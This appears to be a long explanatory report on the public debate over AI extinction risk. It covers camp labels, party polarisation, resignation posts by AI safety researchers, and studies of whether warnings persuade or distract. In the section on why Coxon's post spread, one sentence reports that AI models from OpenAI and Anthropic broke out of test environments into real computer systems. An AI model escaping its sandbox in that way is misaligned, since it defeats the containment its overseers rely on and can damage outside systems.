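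People worried about AI risk mostly say they want the benefits of AI and want humanity to be around to enjoy them. Accelerationists say they are the ones saving lives. Prospect magazine explains that they expect AI to help solve humanity's great problems, so they see every delay as a harm to future generations. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, promises "the most magical age in human history" and accuses everyone telling the extinction story of selling something. Accelerationists, many of whom make their own fortunes from AI, also describe their opponents as a well-financed "cult" and as a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals, according to eNCA.

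AFP's groups are so loose that Amodei, whose company builds some of the most powerful AI in the world, and Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build it, both count as doomers. The guide also has no group for people who care mainly about harm AI is already doing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, rejects the choice between apocalypse and redemption because it leaves out data centres and AI weapons. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (June 2023) had already counted "at least three extremes", represented by people warding off doomsday, Andreessen, and Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology companies.

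### Where the labels came from

In the 2000s, people on internet forums used "doomer" for those who expected oil shortages to bring down civilisation. By 2023 sceptics and reporters were using it for anyone who feared AI. Many of the people it describes dislike it because it suggests a gloomy temperament rather than a conclusion, and doesn't distinguish a 10% chance of extinction from a 99% one. A few have cheerfully adopted it, including the podcaster Liron Shapira, who calls his show *Doom Debates*.

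"Accelerationism" also began as a critic's word. The theorist Benjamin Noys popularised it around 2010 for an idea he opposed, that the way past capitalism is to speed it up. In 2022 a few pseudonymous Twitter users started "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a name that mocks effective altruism. Andreessen and Tan, its best-known adherents, chose the label themselves by adding "e/acc" to their profiles. Supporters also spread the insult "decel", short for decelerationist. It is unclear who used it first, and its resemblance to "incel" is probably part of the appeal. Hardly anyone accepts the label, and campaigners for slower development usually talk about a "pause" instead.

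The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL" to criticise a bundle of ideologies that they think drives the pursuit of AGI. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, these are hopes of transforming humanity through technology, and moral views that give great weight to doing the most good or to the distant future. Andreessen has embraced the term, according to Prospect, but most researchers worried about extinction have not. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes their objections that the term runs separate ideas together and that preventing a disaster is worthwhile whatever one thinks of longtermism. The label also puts Yudkowsky and Andreessen in one group, although each thinks the other's plans could lead to an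 enormous number of deaths.

People on all sides of the AI debate claim the word "safety". Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compares it to "election integrity", which all politicians support but define differently. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic, also claims the word, distinguishing "AI safety" from "AI doom" in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

### Eight combinations and two famous camps

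Suppose an interviewer asks people three yes-or-no questions. Will AGI arrive within about five years? Is there a substantial risk that it will cause an existential catastrophe? Should developers slow down? All eight possible sets of answers are consistent, but people in the public debate mostly recognise two. The doomer answers yes to everything, while the accelerationist expects AGI soon, thinks it is safe and wants faster development. The table places people by their public statements, some of which are a few years old.

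| Soon? | Dangerous? | Slow down? | Who holds the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Daniel Kokotajlo |
| Yes | Yes | No | Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States must build it first |
| Yes | No | Yes | No obvious public figure; it would suit someone who fears mass unemployment but not extinction |
| Yes | No | No | Jensen Huang |
| No | Yes | Yes | Stuart Russell, who signed a call for a pause in 2023 while arguing that AGI needed further breakthroughs |
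| No | Yes | No | No obvious public figure; it would suit someone who thinks there is plenty of time for safety research |
| No | No | Yes | Paris Marx and many opponents of data centres |
| No | No | No | Yann LeCun |

AFP's guide puts Huang and LeCun in the same camp because both dismiss the danger. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) reports that Huang calls the idea of AI wiping out humanity nonsense. But Huang sells the chips that run today's language models, and LeCun thinks those models are a dead end. Marx agrees with LeCun that extinction is a fantasy and with Kokotajlo that the industry needs restraining, though for quite different reasons.

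Sorting would justify ignoring the other six combinations if it were strong enough that hardly anybody held them. A simple model shows how strong it would have to be. Suppose half of people answer yes to each question, their answers about danger and slowing down have a correlation of $r$, and their view of timing has no bearing on either. The share who give the same answer about danger and slowing down is $(1+r)/2$. Half of those people expect AGI soon, so the two famous camps contain

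$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1+r}{2} = \frac{1+r}{4}$$

of the population. Field, who found clusters of belief among AI experts, counted two beliefs as linked from a correlation of 0.25. At that level the two camps would contain 31% of people, barely more than the 25% expected if the answers had nothing to do with one another. Even a perfect correlation would bring the figure only to 50%, because everyone who expects AGI later would still be outside both camps. The real shares depend on who answers, but it would take a very unusual population for two combinations to cover nearly everyone.

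### The pause letter and the reply to it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. The signatories asked whether society should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate all the jobs, and perhaps one day replace humans. To support their warnings, they cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others on the harms of large language models.

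Within days, Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors published a reply to the letter, which had cited their work. They accused the signatories of spreading fear and hype about imaginary systems when companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted regulators to address these harms. But they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, and had made some of these proposals themselves two years before.

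Reporters often say that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" became opposing sides over the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, though Bristow and colleagues trace the tension back several years. The signatories did not all belong to one side. Gary Marcus signed although he was sceptical that language models would lead to AGI, and Elon Musk signed in the same month that he incorporated xAI to build a competitor to GPT-4. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too little. No major laboratory paused in response to the letter.

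### Whether the two sides are real

*Views on AI aren't binary* disputes the division of the debate into two camps. It capitalises the names of the stereotypes, "Ethics" and "Alignment", to distinguish them from real people. The stereotypical Ethics researcher worries about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, blames society, and thinks recent progress is hype. The stereotypical Alignment researcher worries about extinction, treats it as a technical problem, and takes the progress seriously. Ethics researchers complain that Alignment is a narrow, wealthy group that gets the money and attention, and that people in it have dismissed discrimination as a "pet issue". Alignment researchers complain that they are answered with insults, and that critics dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect" without considering what such models might become.

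Bristow and colleagues argue that many people fit neither description, and that the two groups agree about a good deal. Neither group trusts technology companies to police themselves, and both think competition makes companies careless and support many of the same regulations. The political left and right each include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't. Other groups include security professionals, open-source developers, and followers of "d/acc", who want to speed up defensive technologies in particular.

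They think the false picture does harm because people start to behave as it describes. When opinions come in fixed bundles, there are fewer "surprising validators", their term for people who can vouch for an opponent's point because their own side trusts them. Examples are an ethics researcher who says recent advances are not all snake oil and a safety researcher who criticises colleagues for ignoring discrimination. If such people keep quiet, each may believe that nobody else on their side has doubts. Disagreement can then turn into what conflict researchers call high conflict, in which beating the other side matters more than the original question.

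This is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from research on other political conflicts, and nobody has measured the process in the AI debate. Bristow and colleagues also claim that the media exaggerate the hostility, but they considered the subject so sensitive that they withheld several references and the names of everyone who commented on drafts.

There is a good case that the conflict would continue even if both sides were more polite. *Views on AI aren't binary* itself identifies a root disagreement about whether people will eventually be able to build AI that nobody can control. Alignment researchers expect that they will, and Ethics researchers think this very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible will see every grant spent on it as wasted. The two groups also tend to have different values. One wants to protect as many people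 as possible, including future generations, and the other gives priority to people who are already badly off. Learning that they agree about watermarks won't settle either difference.

In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, the security expert Bruce Schneier treats the public statements as cover for battles between factions. Recent spending supports his view. According to eNCA, Andreessen and his allies fund political action committees that back pro-AI candidates in both parties, and Anthropic is leading an effort to match them. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen points out that these worldviews influence where billions of dollars go and which policies get written. He discloses that one of the main funders of AI safety supports the journalism centre he works for.

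A fight over a particular law can split people into two camps, even though their beliefs are more varied than that. A legislator can only vote yes or no, so people with all eight sets of answers have to end up on one of two sides. The sides don't have to be the usual ones. Justen's example is an AI bill that put Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, on the same side as the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren.

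### Democrats and Republicans

In 2024, Axios described a quarrel over AI safety within Silicon Valley as a partisan battlefield. Whether Democrats and Republicans disagree about AI is a separate question, and the answer varies with what pollsters ask. General unease barely differed by party in a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

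Opinions about AI's economic effects look more partisan. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada by the political scientist Sophie Borwein and colleagues. They divided respondents into four groups based on how they expected AI to affect jobs, prices and product quality. People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to prevent or delay job losses, while optimists preferred policies to help workers retrain. These beliefs were associated with party preference, which is evidence of sorting but not of issue polarisation, because a single survey can't show whether the parties are moving apart.

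Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that left-right ideology made no difference to people's general support for regulating AI or to which regulatory schemes they preferred, but seeing AI as risky did. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and asked them to choose between pairs of imaginary schemes. A scheme that put safety ahead of innovation was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen. This is evidence against ideological sorting, but it is weak evidence about American parties, because Americans made up only 14% of the sample and pooling seven countries could hide a split in one of them.

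None of these surveys compares the parties' views on extinction, and all of them predate the alarm of September 2026. An earlier study gives some idea of how that alarm might become partisan. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed all 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices. About 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. About 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties differed much more over how government should respond. Formal government regulation was favored by 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, and Republicans were 31 points less supportive of expanding the government's AI staff and expertise.

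The survey included only roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error on a difference between them is about 16 or 17 points. The 29-point gap over formal regulation is therefore probably real, but the true gap over social risks could easily be 15 points rather than the measured 6. The survey is too small to establish that the parties agreed about those risks.

Jacobson and colleagues also followed five state bills through hearings and votes, and identified four things that can set off a party split: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who testifies, and which existing policy area the bill falls into. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican proposed a bill on the algorithms that estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The original version required proof that the algorithms were free of bias, and some legislators objected that there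 was no racial bias to find. The sponsor dropped that requirement but kept the one for transparency, and the bill passed unanimously. Support from the bail industry, whose business the algorithms threatened, also helped.

Colorado's legislators voted strictly along party lines in 2021 on a bill about AI in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations testified on one side and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups on the other, but no academics testified. A year later, a bill on facial recognition won some Republican votes, including from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics gave evidence, all in favour. The study covers only five bills, too few to show that the witnesses made the difference. All five became law, so it leaves out bills that failed because of partisanship. It also covers only how politicians divided over ordinary uses of AI, before ChatGPT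 existed.

In September 2026 politicians from both parties reacted to the Anthropic researchers' warnings. Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The Republican senator Ted Cruz, who usually advocates light regulation, spoke on television about legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", and the Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026). Digital Journal's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026) reports that Sanders and Bannon both spoke at a conference in Washington a few days later. They agreed that AI was dangerous if left unchecked and that Washington was moving too slowly,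 according to Barrett (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*.

These statements are evidence against sorting by party among politicians, but only on whether to worry. The Future of Life Institute hosted the conference and had good reason to invite speakers from both ends of politics. Cruz mentioned legislation, but that doesn't mean he supports Sanders's bill. According to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), that bill would also create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, the kind of tool that divided the state legislators. Trump, meanwhile, said he wasn't worried about AI causing human extinction but was worried about losing the AI race.

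Republicans are also divided. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a report from a conservative family-policy institute, criticise their party's leaders for trying twice to stop states from regulating AI. What happens next may depend on how voters form opinions, and Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, sets out two theories of this from political science. If voters follow their party's leaders, Republican opinion on AI will follow the leaders' views. If voters choose parties that match their existing commitments, AI will divide people along those commitments whatever the leaders prefer. Trump and Bannon are sending Republican voters opposite signals, so later polls could help test the two theories.

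There is very little evidence on affective polarisation. Calling opponents a cult is certainly hostile, but that is hostility between camps, and a few venture capitalists on X don't represent a wider group. To measure affective polarisation properly, researchers would have to ask people how warmly they feel towards those who fear AI and those who don't.

### Replacing labels with probabilities

In December 2023 Rob Bensinger of MIRI complained that arguments about AI on Twitter had become about whether someone belonged to the "Rightthink Tribe" or the "Wrongthink Tribe". He wanted more concrete claims and fewer slogans, so he made a one-page form, the "views snapshot", where people could fill in probabilities for a series of statements about AI and post the result. He encouraged regular users of the site to share theirs or design their own version, and another user built a web page for the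 form.

Replacing probabilities with labels loses information. Suppose one person gives 45% to each of three statements and another gives 55%. Rounded to yes or no, they disagree on all three, though they are only ten points apart on each. Someone who gives 99% to all three would count as the second person's ally, despite being 44 points away. A snapshot of each person's probabilities also shows unusual combinations of views, and two people comparing theirs can quickly find the statement they disagree on most.

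Bensinger admitted that he had left out many important questions, and anyone who doesn't think in probabilities, or cares mostly about present harms, has little reason to fill in the form. He sensibly warned readers not to look at his answers first if they wanted to avoid being influenced by them. But people who post their snapshots on X will see their friends' answers before answering, and a row of high numbers can signal which camp someone belongs to just as well as the word "doomer" can.

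Doom or Bloom, a 2026 website, invites visitors to map their views of AI and compare them with those of public figures. Its front page places those figures on a single line from doom to bloom. Ed Zitron, a writer who thinks the AI industry is a financial bubble, appears between Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence within a few years, and Hinton.

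## Whom expert warnings reach and persuade

Most people belong to none of these camps and think about AI risk only when a warning reaches them. Reach is how many people see a warning, and persuasion is how much it changes their views. A post can reach a huge number of people and persuade hardly anyone, since people also share posts they already agree with or want to mock.

### Three resignation posts

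On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Two people more senior than Coxon had already issued public warnings when they left AI companies. Jan Leike had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, and Mrinank Sharma had led a safety team at Anthropic. The view counts in the table come from Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

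| | Leike | Sharma | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Warning | safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | "the world is in peril" | AI companies are "gambling with our lives" |
| Views | 6.1 million | about 1 million in 48 hours | over 100 million within days |

According to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Coxon's post had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but views are not a count of people, since one person can account for several views and scrolling past a post can count as one. The counts also cover different periods, but neither problem comes close to explaining a hundredfold difference between Coxon's views and Sharma's.

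In a thread of seven posts, Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound calm in the press express fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they felt they had to develop powerful AI first because nobody else would act responsibly. He was optimistic that companies could coordinate, and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

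### Why Coxon's post spread

Lichtenberg's main explanation is public anger about data centres. People who already resented the AI industry would have been more willing to listen to a warning that AI might kill them. Data centres weren't a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023. Several polling organisations found that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices.

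However, Coxon didn't mention data centres, and this explanation doesn't easily account for the response to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026. Opinion had already turned by then, and the signatories included far more prominent people than Coxon, but the letter drew much less attention.

Support from Coxon's colleagues probably helped. Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Two more of the company's safety researchers backed Coxon, and one called his account "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. This broad agreement made a much better news story than the dispute readers might have expected between a company and a disgruntled former employee.

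Leike's and Coxon's posts differ more in wording than Lichtenberg suggests in calling them nearly identical. Leike complained about a company's priorities, while Coxon said that everyone might be dead by 2030. The danger had also become easier to believe by the time Coxon posted, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Coxon referred to one of those attacks.

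The platform may have made a difference, since Coxon's colleagues and the reporters who cover them were already on X. Lichtenberg also suggests that a post can spread widely for mundane reasons, such as the algorithm's timing or which accounts happen to share it first. But Leike also posted on X, so its audience can't be the whole explanation.

A further possibility is an availability cascade, an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. A widely repeated warning comes to mind easily and so seems more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. This can happen whether the warning is true or false. It also makes agreement look more widespread than it is, because people hear the same claim from many people.

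None of these causes has to be large. Suppose $N$ people see a post directly, and each viewer brings in $R$ more viewers on average, where $R$ is less than 1. The total audience is

$$N\left(1 + R + R^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{N}{1-R}.$$

If $N$ is 100,000 and $R$ is 0.9, the post gets a million views. If $R$ is 0.999, it gets 100 million. An 11% increase in how much people pass the post on therefore multiplies its audience by a hundred. These values are illustrative, but they suggest that it may be a mistake to look for one big cause. Three posts are also too few to separate the causes.

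Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher who thinks fears of extinction are misguided, argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that the effective altruism movement orchestrated the publicity around Coxon's thread. He notes that Coxon had links to organisations funded by the movement before he worked on large AI models, and concludes that Coxon brought his fears to the job instead of acquiring them there. If so, that is a good reason not to treat the thread purely as a report of what an insider saw. But Goertzel's evidence of coordination is circumstantial, and the movement already existed when Leike and Sharma resigned, so it doesn't explain why Coxon's thread did so much better. Goertzel also thinks Coxon's fears are heartfelt. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, Coxon said he left two months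 before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, which is decent evidence that he is sincere, though not that he is right.

A post's reach is evidence that its claims are true only if true warnings tend to spread further than false ones. The audience for warnings about AI grew a hundredfold between February and September 2026, but the danger did not. For the same reason, wide reach isn't a sign of hype or hysteria either. If the break-outs over the summer made Coxon's warning spread, then a reader should count the break-outs as evidence and ignore the view count. Hubinger's reply is also some evidence, since he was in a position to contradict Coxon and didn't.

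### Whether arguments change people's estimates

Citing experts may be a poor way to persuade the public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

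The argument from expert opinion was the least effective of the eleven arguments, although people often use it in public to justify their concern. The most effective arguments were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a dangerous new agent were less effective.

This doesn't necessarily mean that people distrust experts. The argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, but participants' initial estimates had a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. A commenter on the poll suggested that people moved towards the experts' number, which for most of them would have meant moving down. Someone who started at 11% and deferred to the experts completely would have finished at 5%, which the poll would have counted as a failure of persuasion. Campaigners who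 quote the 5% figure to alarm people could be reassuring those who already think the risk is higher.

The ranking of arguments could also be due to chance. If AI Impacts divided the 500 people evenly, about 45 read each argument. With so few readers, the share moving up minus the share moving down has a margin of error of about 17 points for each argument, and that difference was only 5 points across the whole poll. Participants also rated the control, a statement that AI might contribute substantially to music production, the third most compelling of the eleven arguments.

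Counterarguments had a much clearer effect. In some of the smaller rounds, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. When AI Impacts removed the objections, estimates rose slightly overall. Another comment proposed adding a reply to each objection, to test whether people respond to the content or only to whichever side comes last. This is well worth trying, since most people who hear a public debate about AI also hear objections.

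### The Harvard event

People at a Harvard event in March 2026 moved further towards concern, even though they heard objections. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

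In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report on an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom answered the same anonymous survey before and after it. Participants picked a range for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The average estimate, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it.

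| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table excludes one person who had heard nothing about the subject before. Participants already familiar with the subject hadn't started with higher estimates, so having less room to move up doesn't explain their smaller increase. The obvious explanation is that they had already heard the arguments. The survey results fit equally well with newcomers learning something important and with newcomers being easy to sway. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most.

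The result for experts rests on only two people who changed their minds, both of whom moved down. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, there would have been a one in four chance of both moving down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but admit that the sample is too small to show this. The short texts that Field gave AI experts also hardly changed their views.

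Self-selection limits whom the results apply to. The audience's estimates were far above those of AI researchers even before the event, and people who chose to come may also have been unusually open to Soares's case. Another 40 people answered the first survey but have no matching second one. If people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the results from the remaining 89 overstate how persuasive the event was.

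Without a control group, it is harder to say what caused the change. Some people give different answers when asked the same question twice, as AI Impacts' participants did, and others may have felt they ought to be more worried after an hour on the subject. A control group that attended a talk on something else and answered the same two surveys would have shown how much to subtract from the rise. The statistical tests rule out chance as the cause of the overall rise, but they can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from that of social pressure in the room. It also matters that Soares was both the speaker and one of the two people who analysed the results.

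### Whether the speaker matters

A larger study of American and Dutch audiences found an effect about the same size as the one found at Harvard. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, ran ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, watched a video or read a news article about it, and then estimated again. According to Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

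Georgiadis also asked people to list the events most likely to cause extinction, and 40% ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. That figure probably overstates the effect, because it doesn't subtract the people who moved AI down the list. The surveys also had no control group. Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and a commenter warned that its American users are more liberal and better educated than the country as a whole.

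A CNN video featuring the physicist Stephen Hawking seemed to be the most effective item. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggested in a comment that Hawking's reputation as a genius explained why. But another commenter, Jakub Kraus, pointed out that an article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects, and that most of the video was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. Kraus thought Barrat's smooth delivery might explain the video's effect.

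This design can't resolve their disagreement, because the ten items differed in speaker, argument, length and format all at once. To isolate the speaker's effect, researchers would have to show randomly chosen groups the same warning and attribute it to different people, such as a Nobel laureate, a company executive and a junior employee. Kahan and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the scientist's credentials the same and changing his conclusion. Varying the speaker could also test whether a junior employee who gives up money is more convincing than a famous scientist, as Coxon's success might suggest.

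### The charge that extinction warnings are a distraction

Some critics object that extinction warnings are harmful because they distract from damage AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about a future doomsday "when AI poses risks today". The editorial argued that such talk encourages countries to race each other and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion of regulation. The philosopher David Thorstad adds that companies use the subject to look responsible while avoiding pressure to fix the harms they cause now. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords inquiry also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, but it complains that neither side of this argument pays enough attention to poorer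 countries.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms today. The first premise is that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from today's harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and, if so, whether it would be a distraction.

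Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated discussions of their own regulation, usually by playing the risks down. AI companies still respond to present harms that damage their brands, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator that produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues concede some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

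This is a good answer to the strongest version of the charge, that nobody can discuss extinction without neglecting everything else. It is less convincing against the milder charge that attention to present harms, even if it is growing, may be lower than it would have been if nobody had talked about extinction. The political evidence is also from 2024. By September 2026 senators were attending a briefing on extinction and considering a bill to ban superintelligence, so the claim that politicians focus on future systems now looks stronger. But the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, moved to pause or restrict data centres that summer, so present complaints haven't disappeared from politics. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

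### Testing the distraction argument

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction warnings distract the public. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short summaries about the existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, or to a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

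Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, people who read them also thought AI was slightly more capable of causing those immediate harms. Whatever people had read, they rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

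One result did match what the critics would predict. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses across the three studies. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction. With an implied margin of error of about 0.3 points, that experiment rules out a fall as large as 0.42 points but not a small one.

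These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people who start worrying about extinction stop worrying about bias. But critics like Thorstad were mainly concerned with companies and politicians. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of harm as serious, but a parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings a year must drop one subject to take on another, and charities and research funders face the same choice with money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines read once, whereas the critics object to years of coverage. Counting hearings, grants and news stories on each subject before and after events like Coxon's resignation would test their claim more directly, though it would still be hard to know what would have happened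 otherwise.

### Jobs and children as alternatives

Some people who are worried about extinction think campaigners should talk about other harms instead. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that most people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They want campaigners to build support for regulation by talking about harms that people can easily picture. In a reversal of the distraction argument, they expect concern about these present harms to help reduce catastrophic risks too.

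In October 2025, a study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Forced choices have an advantage over ratings because respondents can't call everything important. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

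The test measured which messages people prefer, so it can't show that extinction warnings have no effect. A message that came last out of six could still persuade many people. With only three messages per theme, a single badly written message can also lower the whole theme's result, which Trippenbach and colleagues say happened with mental health. Their focus groups complicate the case for talking about jobs. People cared a lot about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

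Trippenbach and colleagues wrote ten months before Coxon resigned, and some of their evidence is now out of date. They argued that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had produced no mass mobilisation, and noted that hardly anyone searched for "AI extinction" online. Coxon's audience shows that a blunt warning about extinction can get people's attention. But if Lichtenberg is right that anger about data centres had made people receptive, concrete grievances made that possible, much as Trippenbach and colleagues would expect. Neither the message test nor the view count measures whether anybody signed a petition or contacted a politician, which is what campaigners on both subjects want people to do.

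## How researchers study the debate through online posts

To learn how people respond to a warning about AI, which view counts don't show, researchers choose accounts or forums and collect their posts and replies. There are usually far more than anyone could read, so they use software to label each post's topic and the position it takes, and have people check a sample of the labels. They also map who follows or answers whom. The choice of accounts or forums matters most, because careful labelling can't make up for people whose posts the researchers never collected.

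### Choosing whose posts to collect

In November 2023 OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and rehired him five days later. The peer-reviewed study *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy* (Stanusch and Rogers, 2026) compared posts about these events on X and LinkedIn. X had closed its research access in 2023, so the researchers had to scrape the site, copying posts through a browser against the platform's rules. X also limited them to a few hundred posts per account per day.

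To choose X accounts, the researchers ran six Google searches on AI research, justice, safety, ethics, risk and harms, and listed 101 organisations from the results. They then took up to three people from each organisation's staff page in the order listed, so most were chief executives and managers. They collected about 1,700 posts from these accounts, of which roughly 280 mentioned Altman or OpenAI. On LinkedIn, they searched for Altman's name and collected 1,900 posts.

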